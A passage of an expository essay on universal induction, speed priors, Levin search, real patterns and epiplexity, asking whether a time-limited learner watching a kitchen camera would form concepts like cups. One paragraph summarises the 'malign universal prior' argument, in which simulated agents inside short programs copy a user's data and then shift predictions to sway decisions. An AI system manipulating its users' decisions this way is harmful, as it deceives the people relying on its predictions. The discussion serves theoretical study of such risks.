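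### Neth's dilemma

Defenders have a standard answer to the worry about machines and another to the worry about computability. Neth argues that they cannot use both.

The predictions of universal priors based on different machines converge. Each prior dominates the others, so they all agree on which events have probability zero. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then implies that each prior gives probability 1 to its predictions converging with those of any other universal prior as data accumulate. For any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, but each prior gives those sequences a total probability of zero. Long-run convergence does not settle the choice between green and grue before the switching date.

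Universal induction is not computable, but we can approximate it, for example by limiting how long the search for short programs may run. Solomonoff described his theory as a gold standard for practical systems.

But the approximations need not converge with one another. By Putnam's argument, each computable approximation must give probability zero to some infinite computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different ones. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem then does not apply. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart about such cases. If one predictor gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two becoming as opposed as possible as they learn from the same data.

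We could avoid this by accepting only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. But they would then all exclude some computable sequence from the start, and universal induction was supposed to exclude none. We could instead say that the learner's real prior is the uncomputable one and that the approximation is only a tool for calculating with it. Neth grants that this would solve the problem, but doubts that a physical learner could have an uncomputable prior. Everything a finite machine does follows a computable rule, so it is hard to see what facts about the machine would make one particular uncomputable prior its own.

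Neth's argument leaves open how often sensible approximations will disagree in practice. Two programs predicting what happens at the same counter might always agree. But the theorem no longer guarantees that they will, so we would need evidence about the particular programs and the data they receive.

Sterkenburg adds that calling a method an approximation of universal induction tells us very little about it. Any computable method counts as one for some choice of universal machine and limit on computing. Even a program that watched the kitchen and learned only the flicker of the tube would count. Whoever builds a limited learner therefore has to choose both the machine and the method of approximation, and cannot justify either choice by the guarantees that hold for unlimited computing.

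### Good predictions from unintelligible programs

If we could agree on a natural machine, a learner with unlimited computing would predict the kitchen stream extremely well. It would also pass the labelling test for cups, as long as some reasonably short program gave the right labels.

Good predictions don't guarantee that the learner's model contains a reusable part for cups. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that, from a purely practical point of view, only the predictions matter, because models help us only through the decisions they support. Their theorems bound the learner's errors but don't restrict how the successful programs are organised. If one program has a routine for cups and another produces the same output without one, the universal prior adds their weights.

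The choice of machine affects the parts of a program as well as its length. On a machine with a built-in operation for solid objects, a short program for the kitchen stream might call that operation whenever a mug moved. On another machine, the shortest program might do the same work by a quite different method. The invariance theorem ensures that the two lengths differ by no more than a constant. Neither the theorem nor convergence, which concerns only the predictions, implies that the two programs have corresponding parts.

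Making a program shorter can also make it harder to read. A programmer who writes one routine for mugs and another for kettles may repeat some code in each so that both are easy to follow. The shortest program would leave out that repetition. It might even use one piece of code for the curve of a handle and the flicker of a lamp, because the same arithmetic works for both.

A shortest program provably has almost no redundancy, so its digits must look almost random. If a much shorter program could print those digits, we could run it and then run its output, producing the original data from fewer digits than the shortest program has, which is a contradiction. An outsider therefore could not find the concept of a cup as a repeated pattern in the program's digits. But the proof applies only to the written program, so the concept might still appear as a recognisable part of the computation when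 the program runs, just as compressed text becomes readable when decompressed.

Rathmanner and Hutter think that the laws of physics are computable, given random digits where quantum mechanics needs them. If so, a program could predict the camera's images without tracking objects, by calculating the motion of every particle in and around the kitchen and the light that reaches the camera. It would predict when a mug reappears from behind the kettle without any routine for mugs. It would need extra digits to specify the starting conditions and the camera's location, and nobody knows whether the total would be shorter than a program that tracked objects. The calculation would take vastly longer than the events in the kitchen, but the universal prior does not penalize running time.

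## Limits on computing time, 1973 onward

Even if a program that tracks every particle in the kitchen is short, no computer could run it fast enough to predict the next frame. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. A learner that also weighed running time might track something coarser and quicker to compute than particles, perhaps something like a cup. Researchers have added running time to universal induction in several ways, which differ in when they favor a fast program over a short one.

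### Levin's search

In 1973 Levin published a two-page paper on problems whose solutions are easy to check. He stated that one search method solves all of them about as fast as possible. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes what was probably this method. It starts with a time limit of T steps and runs each program for a fraction of T equal to the program's prior probability. If no program solves the problem in its allotted time, the method doubles T and tries again.

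A program of L bits with probability 2^(−L) gets T/2^L steps. If it needs t steps, it succeeds once T reaches about 2^L × t. The base-2 logarithm of that number is L + log₂ t, and Levin's measure Kt is the smallest such value among the programs that output x:

Kt(x) = the minimum of (length of p + log₂ of the running time of p), over every program p that outputs x.

Doubling a program's running time therefore counts as much as adding one bit to its length. This is because there are twice as many strings of eleven bits as of ten, so searching programs one bit longer takes about as much work as letting every program run twice as long.

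"About as fast as possible" allows for a very large constant factor. If the best program for a problem has 100 bits, the search may take 2^100 times as long as that program, or about 10^30 times. The search still counts as optimal because this factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

### A short slow program and a longer fast one

Suppose two programs output the same data. Program A is 100 bits long and needs 2^60 steps, while program B is 140 bits long and needs 2^10. On a computer that runs a billion steps a second, A takes about 36 years and B about a microsecond.

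A is 40 bits shorter than B, but Kt is 160 for A and 150 for B, so it favours B by 10. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) turned Kt into a prior by giving each program the weight 2^(−length) divided by its running time. B then has about a thousand times the weight of A.

Schmidhuber's own speed prior gives the opposite answer. It is the probability that a coin-tossing procedure outputs the data. The procedure starts with an allowance of one step. Whenever the program requires more time, heads doubles the allowance and tails ends the run. Whenever the program requires another digit, a toss supplies it but the allowance is halved, so another toss must land heads to restore it. Each digit of the program therefore adds two bits to its total, and each doubling of the running time adds one. The total is 200 + 60 = 260 bits for A and 280 + 10 =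 290 for B, which makes A more probable.

| Rule | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 100 | 140 | A leads by 40 bits |
| Kt | 160 | 150 | B leads by 10 bits |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 260 | 290 | A leads by 30 bits |
| Length, with a cap of 2^40 steps | excluded | 140 | only B remains |

Kt penalizes each doubling of computing time as much as one extra bit of program length, and Schmidhuber's prior penalizes it half as much. A and B would tie at a penalty of 0.8 bits per doubling, so the two priors rank them in opposite orders. Both priors grew out of the same kind of search, so we can't choose between them by appealing to efficient search.

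### Particles and objects

Here A stands for the exact microscopic laws of the kitchen, and B for a rougher model of larger objects. This interpretation, the program lengths and the running times are all assumptions. Only the ranking under each rule is derived, by arithmetic from the lengths and running times. Nobody has written either program for a real kitchen.

The least realistic assumption may be that B is only 40 bits longer. Forty bits is five bytes, and a model of cups, plates and the ways people move them could easily be thousands of bits longer than a statement of physical laws. If B were 1,000 bits longer, it would have the lower Kt only if A took more than 2^1,000 times as long to run. The kitchen contains very roughly 10^28 atoms. If A's running time were proportional to their number, that factor would add only about 93 bits to A's Kt. But A might also need a vast number of digits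 to specify where all the particles start. B would then be shorter as well as faster, and would rank first even without the time penalty.

A rougher model will probably also predict less accurately, and correcting its errors takes extra bits. Suppose B loses 0.001 bits more per frame than A. If both running times grow in proportion to the number of frames, the difference between their logarithms stays at 50 bits, so B's lead under Kt starts at 10 bits and shrinks. The lead is gone after 10,000 frames, which is less than seven minutes of video at 25 frames a second, and a learner using Kt would favour the particle model, A, from then on. Under the cap of 2^40 steps, A would stay excluded however much video the learner saw.

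Running time can matter more in the long run if it grows faster for one program than for the other. Filan and colleagues prove that if some program outputs the first n digits of a sequence within f(n) steps, programs whose running times grow faster than f(n) eventually contribute a negligible share of the prior for that sequence. But a particle simulation and an object model might each do a fixed amount of work per frame. The theorem would then not show that either program's share becomes negligible, however much their work per frame differs.

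### What the speed priors can predict

The earlier bound for universal induction limited the learner's extra loss to the length of the correct program. The Kt-based prior adds the logarithm of the running time to this bound. For example, if a 140-bit program outputs n frames in n² steps, the learner's total log loss over the first million frames is at most about 140 + 40 = 180 bits. For Schmidhuber's prior, the bound is 280 + 40 = 320 bits, apart from a small constant.

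For random sources, Filan and colleagues assume that a program can estimate the probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning that its running time stays below some fixed power of n. If a predictor who knows the source has an expected total loss of L, the learner's extra loss is at most

2D + 2√(LD),

where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This holds for any loss function with values between 0 and 1. On a sequence without randomness, the number of errors therefore grows at most logarithmically.

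They could prove this only for their own prior. They have a similar bound for Schmidhuber's prior, but only for sequences without randomness. A program that outputs random data has to contain the random digits, and his prior counts each digit as two bits instead of one. The bound can then grow in proportion to the length of the data, which makes it useless. The kitchen camera's sensor produces noise in every frame, so this limitation applies to the kind of data a learner would receive.

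Both priors are computable, unlike the universal prior, but the methods that Filan and colleagues give take time exponential in the length of the data for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential for theirs. They also prove that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time. If one could, a polynomial-time program could use it to generate a sequence that made all of the prior's predictions wrong. This would violate the loss bound, under which the prior makes few errors on any sequence generated in polynomial time.

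On data that some program generates in polynomial time, the computing time falls to polynomial for Schmidhuber's prior and exponential for the Kt-based one. Schmidhuber's prior is faster to compute, but the Kt-based prior has a better guarantee on noisy data.

### Reusing what earlier searches found

Even B, which a learner could easily run, would take far too long to find by direct search. Filan and colleagues describe a version of Levin's search that works in phases, and the first k phases take 2^(k+1)(k−1) + 2 steps. B first succeeds in phase 150, after as many as 4 × 10^47 steps. A machine doing 10^18 steps a second would need about a trillion times the age of the universe to do that many.

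Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* shortens the search by keeping solutions to earlier problems in memory, where later programs can call or adapt them. If 100 of B's 140 bits form a routine that the learner already has and can call with 10 bits, the learner only has to find a 50-bit program with a Kt score of 60. The same machine would find that program in just over two minutes.

A learner that searches repeatedly with limited time gains a great deal by keeping routines that will be useful again. This is a better reason to expect reusable parts than the universal prior provides. If many tasks involved cups, the learner might keep a routine for cups.

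In Schmidhuber's tests, the system first learned to write k 1s followed by k 2s, for k up to 30, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days, it found a program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The program solved every version with up to 30 disks, and the largest of these takes more than a billion moves. The system had used part of its solution to the first problem to change how it searched.

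The experiment shows that reuse can make a hard search feasible. It is weaker evidence of which routines a learner would acquire from video, because Schmidhuber chose the tasks, their order and the basic instructions. These included instructions for recursion, in which a routine calls itself, a natural way to solve the puzzle. The learner could have acquired different routines from a different series of tasks.

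### Hard caps

A simpler approach is to fix the maximum program length and number of steps in advance. Sterkenburg describes setting such finite bounds as the usual way to approximate universal induction. Letting the bounds grow without limit would recover the full method.

Filan and colleagues compare their prior with a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. Vovk capped the number of program digits that a source may use and the time it may take, and let both caps grow with the length of the data. With suitable caps, his predictor runs in polynomial time and succeeds on every source within them, but it is not guaranteed to succeed on a source that needs slightly more time. Their Kt-based prior covers every polynomial time limit without one having to be chosen in advance, but it lacks the practical running time of Vovk's method.

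With a cap, a small change in computing power can also change which model the learner uses. In the example, a learner with a cap just below 2^60 steps has to use B. With a cap of 2^60, A becomes available and leads by 40 bits, because a cap ignores running time below the limit. A small upgrade might therefore switch the learner from tracking objects to tracking particles, even though the kitchen and the video are unchanged.

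### Slow laws that may be true

A time penalty lowers the probability of a law because the law is slow to simulate, which seems to have little to do with whether it is true. The problem is worst for quantum mechanics. If an exact simulation on an ordinary computer takes time exponential in the number of particles, the logarithm in Kt is proportional to that number. For a kitchen, the penalty would be around 10^28 bits instead of 93. No experiment could supply enough evidence to overcome it, but physicists do not regard slow simulation as evidence against quantum mechanics.

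Schmidhuber supposed that a machine with limited resources computes the universe, and postulated that the data no method can compute within t steps have a total prior probability of at most about 1/t. From this he predicted that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well" and that apparently random events, such as neutron decay, come from a fast pseudo-random number generator. He also concluded that the universe has a probability of at most 2^(−n) of lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far. Anyone who rejects these claims has reason to reject the postulate too.

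We can limit a learner's computing time without assuming that slower programs are less probable. An engineer may believe the microscopic laws and still calculate with a model of larger objects, because the laws are too slow to use. On this view, the limit applies to the learner and not to the kitchen it is learning about. A speed prior doesn't make this distinction, since it uses a single weight for how probable a program is and how long it takes to run. Limiting the learner's computing time is enough for the question about concepts, because a learner that uses a routine for cups has the concept whether or not it gives the particle laws a high probability.

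Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different worry about slow programs, which Mark Xu set out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Many short programs may simulate whole universes, some of which may contain agents that can reason. If such agents realised that someone was using the universal prior to make decisions, they could make their program's output match that person's data and then change it to influence a decision. Until the change, their program would keep its weight, just as a program for grue does before the switching date. A cap of 2^40 steps would probably exclude such a simulation, along with many harmless slow programs. Kt gives weaker protection, because it adds only 200 bits for a simulation of 2^200 steps, which the simulation could offset by being 25 bytes shorter than a rival program that doesn't manipulate its predictions. In *am i confused about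 the malign universal prior argument*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant notes that the argument works only if understanding a prior well enough to control its predictions takes less computing power than using the prior. Another replies that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. Time limits therefore make this kind of manipulation harder, but only a strict limit clearly rules it out.

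### The machine and the predictor's own complexity

The choice of reference machine still matters, and limiting time gives it another way to affect the result. B's 10-bit lead under Kt is smaller than almost any interpreter. A machine with a built-in operation for moving particles could shorten A by 11 bits and put A ahead.

Machines also differ in speed. Schmidhuber specifies several work tapes because a machine with only one can be quadratically slower. If a change of machine squared both running times and left the program lengths unchanged, A's total would be 100 + 120 = 220 bits and B's would be 140 + 20 = 160. The gap in B's favor would grow from 10 bits to 60. The invariance theorem limits differences in program length to a constant, but this kind of difference grows with the running times.

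Caps also show why Sterkenburg can count even a program that has learned only the tube's flicker as an approximation of universal induction. We can design a universal machine on which every program within the caps imitates the flicker program and all other programs exceed the caps. The machine is still universal, but at those caps the approximation predicts only flicker.

There is a limit to how powerful a short, neutral recipe can make a limited learner. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which first appeared in 2006, proved that a computable predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of at most n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. Learning a sequence here means eventually making no more errors in predicting it.

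The proof extends Putnam's argument by counting bits. A program can generate the sequence that defeats a predictor by running a copy of the predictor and reversing each prediction, so the shortest program for that sequence is at most slightly longer than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate, the sequence that defeats it requires a program of more than n bits, so the predictor can't be much shorter than n bits.

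Legg also showed that about n + 2 log₂ n bits are enough. The predictor stores how many programs of up to n bits go on printing forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have printed the next digit, then copies that digit from one that agrees with the data so far. This may take an enormous amount of time, which the theorem does not limit.

A short program can compute the Kt-based prior as accurately as we like, and the prior makes few errors on any sequence that some program generates in polynomial time, even if that program is very long. This is consistent with Legg's result because the prior takes far longer to compute than the programs it predicts take to run, and the sequence it fails to predict takes correspondingly long to generate. Legg notes that his result also holds for measures of complexity that include time. A predictor that covers every program within given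 limits on length and time must therefore exceed the length limit if it stays within the time limit, give or take the small overhead of reversing its predictions.

For programs of up to 140 bits, that length is only about 18 bytes. The requirement is severe for a learner that must handle every pattern of a million bits, but a learner in a kitchen doesn't have to do that. Legg points out that a simple predictor can learn any endlessly repeating string, however complex the repeated part. A fairly simple learner could also do well in kitchens if its inductive bias suited the patterns there. That bias might favour solid objects, or it might equally favour repeating textures or flicker, since all of these are quick to compute.

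## Patterns that help only a limited observer, 1988 onward

We can't tell from a time limit alone which of the many quickly computed patterns a learner will pick up. The best argument that it would learn the concept of objects comes from small artificial worlds, where we know the exact laws and can work out what an observer with limited time gains by using something other than those laws.

### Gliders

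The best-known of these worlds is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It is a grid of square cells, each live or dead, which all change together in steps called generations. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise it dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live.

A glider is a pattern of five live cells. Here are its first four generations, with # for a live cell:

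```
start      1          2          3          4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

The last picture shows the same shape as the first, one cell lower and one cell to the right. The glider repeats this cycle as long as nothing gets in its way.

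Suppose we want to know where it will be after 400 generations, on an otherwise empty board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. A program that applies the rules to every cell makes 400 million updates. Someone who knows about gliders divides 400 by four and moves the shape 100 cells down and 100 to the right. (A better simulator would skip the empty parts of the board, but on a crowded board it would find little to skip.)

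The shortcut needs a longer description. The rules of Life fit into three sentences, but an observer who relies on objects has to know the shape and speed of the glider, the blocks that never change, the patterns that oscillate, the "guns" that emit gliders, and what happens when any of these collide. Likewise, the object program for the kitchen is longer than the particle program but takes less computing. An observer with unlimited time can run the rules and doesn't need the longer description.

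### Real patterns

After eight generations, a glider has none of the live cells it started with. Runestone Academy's *Realism*, a section of an online textbook, considers the objection that gliders are therefore no more real than constellations. It answers that hurricanes are just patterns of air flow, and that people do not keep the same cells either.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) drew heavily on the Game of Life to argue that patterns of this sort are real. He held that a pattern exists in data if there is a description of the data more efficient than listing every dot, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His example is a set of 900-dot pictures of alternating black and white bars, printed with varying amounts of noise. Listing the dots takes 900 bits. One can instead describe the bars and then list the exceptions, which take about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong. If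 one in four is wrong, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so the total is still below 900 if the description of the bars is short. If half are wrong, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

Gliders pass this test easily, and so do the rules of Life, since one set of data can have several efficient descriptions. Which of them an observer notices depends on its senses and interests. Dennett points out that the bars stand out for us because our visual system detects edges. If someone printed the same 900 bits as a string of letters and digits, we would probably see no pattern. Other creatures might notice patterns that we miss. Interests also affect how much detail is worth keeping. Someone who only needs to know that a picture shows bars with 25% noise will treat any two pictures that fit that description as the same. On a Life board where gliders never meet,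 an observer who only wants the number of live cells can predict it forever by counting five for each glider, without tracking where the gliders are.

Dennett also thought that unlimited computing could leave an observer worse off in one respect. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, a paper in the Spanish journal *Daímon*, he answered an objection from Robert Nozick by arguing that an extraterrestrial who could compute every local chain of physical causes would still miss something real. Similarly, an observer who only ran the rules of Life would predict every cell and never notice a glider.

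The test counts too many patterns as real to determine which ones a learner will acquire. The flicker of the kitchen's fluorescent tube and the sensor's fixed noise both qualify. The test also ignores the time needed to find a pattern. Dennett notes that the digits from a computer's random-number generator are not truly random, because a short description of the generator is enough to reproduce all of them. A screen of such digits therefore contains a real pattern, though someone who sees only the screen may have no practical way to find it.

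### Depth and sophistication

Two measures from 1988 are attempts to separate structure from noise more finely. Charles Bennett's logical depth is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to output a string. A string of a million 0s is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is shallow too, because its shortest program does little more than copy it. A Game of Life board that has run for a million generations from a simple start may be deep.

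Moshe Koppel's measure, called sophistication, is the length of the shortest model whose two-part code for the data has a total length close to the minimum. For the record of the mug, this is the number of bits that describe the mug's persistence.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that both measures put no limit on the observer's time. Two fluids mixing produce very complicated shapes, but a short program with enough time might reproduce them from simple starting conditions, in which case their sophistication is low. A theorem of Chaitin's also implies that no formal system can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above some fixed bound, which on typical machines is often no more than a few thousand bits.

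Adding a time limit does not fix sophistication, because the "model" could then be a tiny program that runs any other program until a deadline and outputs the result. This model fits every string equally well, so everything specific to the string goes into the second part of the code, and the measured structure is a small constant.

### The best model within a time limit

Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, is meant for an observer with a stated limit on computing time. Let X be a source of data, such as all the streams the kitchen camera might send, and let T be the limit. A model is allowed only if it can do two things within T steps: produce samples, and calculate the probability of any given sample. Among these models, P* is the one that minimises

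length of P + expected value of log₂ 1/P(X).

This is a two-part code again. The first part, the length of P*, is the epiplexity S_T(X). The second part, the expected length of the data given P*, is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X). If persistence is the best model of the mug that the observer can run within the time limit, the epiplexity of a million frames is a few hundred bits and the time-bounded entropy is about 81,000 bits.

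When T rises, the total can only fall or stay the same, but either part can grow. The two kitchen programs from the last section both output the data exactly. Raising the cap from 2^40 steps to 2^60 allows the shorter particle program, which lowers the epiplexity from 140 bits to 100, so the observer with less time has more to learn. None of this implies that slow laws are improbable, because T is a cap, unlike the penalties in Kt and the speed priors.

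### Why pseudorandom digits have almost no structure

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast (polynomial-time) test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers rely on such generators, although nobody has proved that they exist.

A pseudorandom generator can turn a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. Its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, and Kt adds only the logarithm of a modest running time. The string is very simple by all these measures, but Finzi and colleagues prove that for a polynomial-time observer it is almost pure noise, with a time-bounded entropy close to a million bits.

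Suppose a fast model claims to save 20 bits on some string of n digits, by giving it a probability of at least 2^(−(n−20)). Probabilities sum to 1, so the model can do this for at most one string in 2^20, and a truly random string will be one of them less than once in a million tries. If the generator's strings were among them noticeably more often, we could tell the generator from coin tosses by checking the model's probabilities. That would be a fast test, and by assumption no fast test works. The same argument applies to every other number of bits, and adding up the cases gives

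H_T ≥ n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where ε is the largest advantage that any fast test has, which is negligible for a good generator, and c is a constant. The second bound follows from the first. A model that treats every digit as a coin toss has a total of about n bits, so the best total is no longer than that, and if the data take up nearly all of it, hardly anything is left for the model.

The observer cannot use the generator itself as the model, because a model has to calculate probabilities. To find the probability of a given string, the observer would have to learn which of the 2^256 seeds produces it, if any does.

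The theory establishes less about sources at the other extreme. Assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This guaranteed growth is very slow, since doubling the length adds only a constant, and they acknowledge that it is far below the growth they see in natural data. The evidence for large amounts of learnable structure therefore comes from experiments.

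### Reading structure from a training curve

Nobody can search all the programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They measure how much a network has learned by counting the bits needed to reproduce its training, because counting the bits needed to store every weight would give too high a figure.

The simpler of the two methods for estimating epiplexity uses the loss curve. We record the network's log loss on each batch of data before it trains on that batch. The estimate is the area between this curve and the final loss. If the losses on five batches are 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, the network has absorbed an estimated 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. The area is large only if the loss keeps falling for a long time.

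This estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. The second method trains a "student" network on samples from a "teacher" network that has learned from the real data. At each step it counts the bits needed to specify the teacher's sample to someone who already has the student, which is roughly the difference between the two networks' predictions. This gives an explicit code for the student with a known running time, but the method is typically two to ten times slower than the first. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger than the second method's, but the two tend to rank datasets in the same order.

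In both methods the time limit covers training as well as prediction, so it includes the computation needed to find the model, which was the main obstacle in Levin's search. A network with N parameters that trains on D tokens (small units of data) and then predicts a test set of D′ tokens uses about 6ND + 2ND′ arithmetic operations. However, the estimates describe only what one family of networks learns with one training method. Finzi and colleagues expect this to affect the size of the estimates more than the ranking of datasets when the gaps between them are large.

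### Three rules and a threshold

Their first experiments use elementary cellular automata, which are simpler relatives of Life. The cells form a single row, and each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns a next state to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. The test set had 100 million tokens. The three generating programs are almost identical, but the results were very different:

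| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | complex, with moving patterns | medium | high |

A second experiment, the most relevant to gliders, used Rule 54, which also has moving patterns that collide in regular ways. The networks now had to predict the row 64 steps ahead. Some had to give the final row directly, while "looped" networks could first write out intermediate rows, in up to sixteen stages. With sixteen stages, each covers only four steps, which makes it much easier to apply the rule itself.

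At low computing budgets the direct networks had the shorter two-part codes, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget the sixteen-stage networks had the shorter codes, and both the total length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Two, four or eight stages gave no advantage. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the direct networks had been learning more and more kinds of moving pattern and their collisions, until there was enough computing to run the short brute-force method.

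This is the strongest evidence so far that a limit can push a learner towards something like objects, but it is indirect because the experiment measured only code lengths and losses. Given how rule 54 behaves, the extra bits plausibly described gliders, but confirming this would require finding parts of the networks that track gliders.

Finzi and colleagues use the same idea to define emergence. They compare two observers, one with much less time than the other. A system counts as emergent if the observers need models of about equal length to predict one step, but the difference in length for predicting many steps grows without limit as the board gets larger. They think Life fits this definition because a larger board has room for more kinds of pattern, but they have not proved it.

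Chess involves a similar trade-off between program length and running time. A short program can find perfect play by searching every continuation, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, has a network with tens of millions of parameters, although the rules of chess take only a few hundred bytes.

Finzi and colleagues regard the sudden drop as unusual. For natural data, the brute-force method would be something like simulating physics, which takes more computing than any real observer has, so they expect more computing to reveal more structure. On that view, a better computer would give the kitchen learner a richer model of the counter. The earlier worry that a small upgrade might switch the learner from modeling objects to modeling particles would apply only near a threshold the learner will never reach.

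The useful pattern does not have to be an object, though. In another test, a language model predicted the state of the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system of three variables, so far ahead that knowing the starting point no longer helped. The model learned the overall butterfly-shaped distribution of states, which shows where the system tends to be but contains nothing that moves or persists like a glider.

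### Hidden causes and reversed games

A predictor may need to work out things that the source of the data never had to. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to infer it from the clues.

They tested this with four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, hiding up to five of the starting cells from the network. The program that made the data only had to run the rule and delete some cells, but the network had to infer the missing cells from the output as it appeared. Its loss settled at one bit per missing cell, which is the theoretical minimum, and the measured epiplexity rose. The computing needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with the number of missing cells, as it would if the network tried every combination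 of their values.

In an easier version, each sequence had 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, and random probabilities determined which symbol followed which. The network received these probabilities for some symbols and had to estimate the rest from the sequence. Epiplexity was highest when some but not all of the probabilities were missing, since the network then had to learn both to use the probabilities it received and to count how often one symbol followed another.

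A mug behind the kettle is also a hidden cause, and these results give some reason to expect that a good predictor will represent it as a latent variable. But the experimenters had built the hidden cells and probabilities into the data, so the correct latent variables were fixed in advance. A kitchen has many candidate latent variables, and we can't tell from these experiments which ones a network would represent.

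The order of the data also matters to an observer with limited time, who can easily multiply two primes but would struggle to factor their product. By Shannon's measure, the primes followed by the product carry as much information as the product followed by the primes. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any one-way function that permutes its inputs, the time-bounded entropy depends on whether the input or the output comes first.

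They then tried the idea on chess games from the website Lichess, with networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters and about 5 billion tokens. In one version the moves came before the final position, which followed mechanically from them. In the other the position came first, and the network had to work out how the players might have reached it. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, though the gap disappeared at small computing budgets.

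After further training on 50,000 examples, a 10-million-parameter network from each version was tested on two new tasks. The networks did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the one that had seen positions first was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the harder order forced it to build a better representation of the board. If so, rearranging a dataset without adding anything to it can change which concepts a limited learner acquires.

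### Text and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, using networks with up to 160 million parameters and up to 6 × 10^18 operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although images had the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, mainly the exact brightness of each pixel.

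For larger datasets they used published scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many networks. With unlimited computing and a test set of D′ tokens, the estimated epiplexity approaches

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D′^(1−β),

where β and D₀ are constants that describe how quickly more data reduces the loss. For a trillion tokens, their constants give about 90 billion bits for language and about 5 billion for images of 32 by 32 pixels. If the images are first converted from pixels into codes for larger visual features, the figure rises to about 14 billion. These values come from the loss-curve method, so they are probably several times too high.

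The kitchen camera sends raw pixels, so nearly everything it records would be noise to a learner of this kind, which would have to learn about cups from the small remainder. The increase from recoding also shows how much the structure a network finds in the same pictures depends on the choice of units, which is made before learning starts.

The result for text is weaker evidence that limits lead to human concepts, since the people who wrote it had already supplied theirs.

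### How much structure, and which

Some evidence links epiplexity to usefulness. One method for choosing training text favours sources on which the loss is falling fastest. It had already improved a 1.3-billion-parameter language model's results on seven tasks when Finzi and colleagues found that it had also raised the measured epiplexity, although its designers were not aiming for that.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to markets and shows how much it depends on the observer. It considers a risk model that learns about crises from simulated prices. If someone gives the model the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices can fall sharply, because the model no longer has a mechanism to discover. So prior knowledge can remove structure that the observer would otherwise learn from the data, just as extra computing can.

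Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, regardless of what that structure is about. A network trained on high-epiplexity data may learn a lot that is irrelevant to a given task.

In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) found a similar gap in a fast approximation of epiplexity that Zhang and Levin had proposed as a training target. They constructed two representations of the same data that had identical scores. A simple classifier could sort the data perfectly using one, but did no better than chance using the other.

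They also trained networks on 1.28 million unlabeled photographs, then tested how accurately a simple classifier could use each network's representation to name what was in a picture. A network trained with the approximate score and partly hidden images reached 7.0% accuracy. Another, trained to make its representation predictable to an observer, reached 3.3%, even though the observer's predictions removed 84% of the error for this network and only 19% for the first. All the accuracies are low, each method had only two training runs, and the counterexample concerns the approximation rather than epiplexity itself. Still, a representation can be rich or predictable without being much use for naming what is in a picture.

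Two learners built on different reference machines could therefore watch the same kitchen and each extract a million bits of structure, one mostly about tableware and the other mostly about how light moves across the tiles.

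## Efficient representation relative to a goal, 2000 onward

Epiplexity weights every bit of structure equally. A learner that can keep only a small part of the structure in the kitchen stream also needs a standard for what to drop, and the number of pixels a pattern helps to predict may be a poor one. A hairline crack in a mug changes a few dozen pixels, while sunlight moving over the tiles changes thousands. A learner with little memory that loses points for every wrong pixel should therefore model the sunlight, even though the maker of a dishwashing robot would much rather it modelled the crack.

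A learner with unlimited resources doesn't face this choice, because the probabilities from universal induction would work for both the café owner and the video company.

### Remembering with fewer bits

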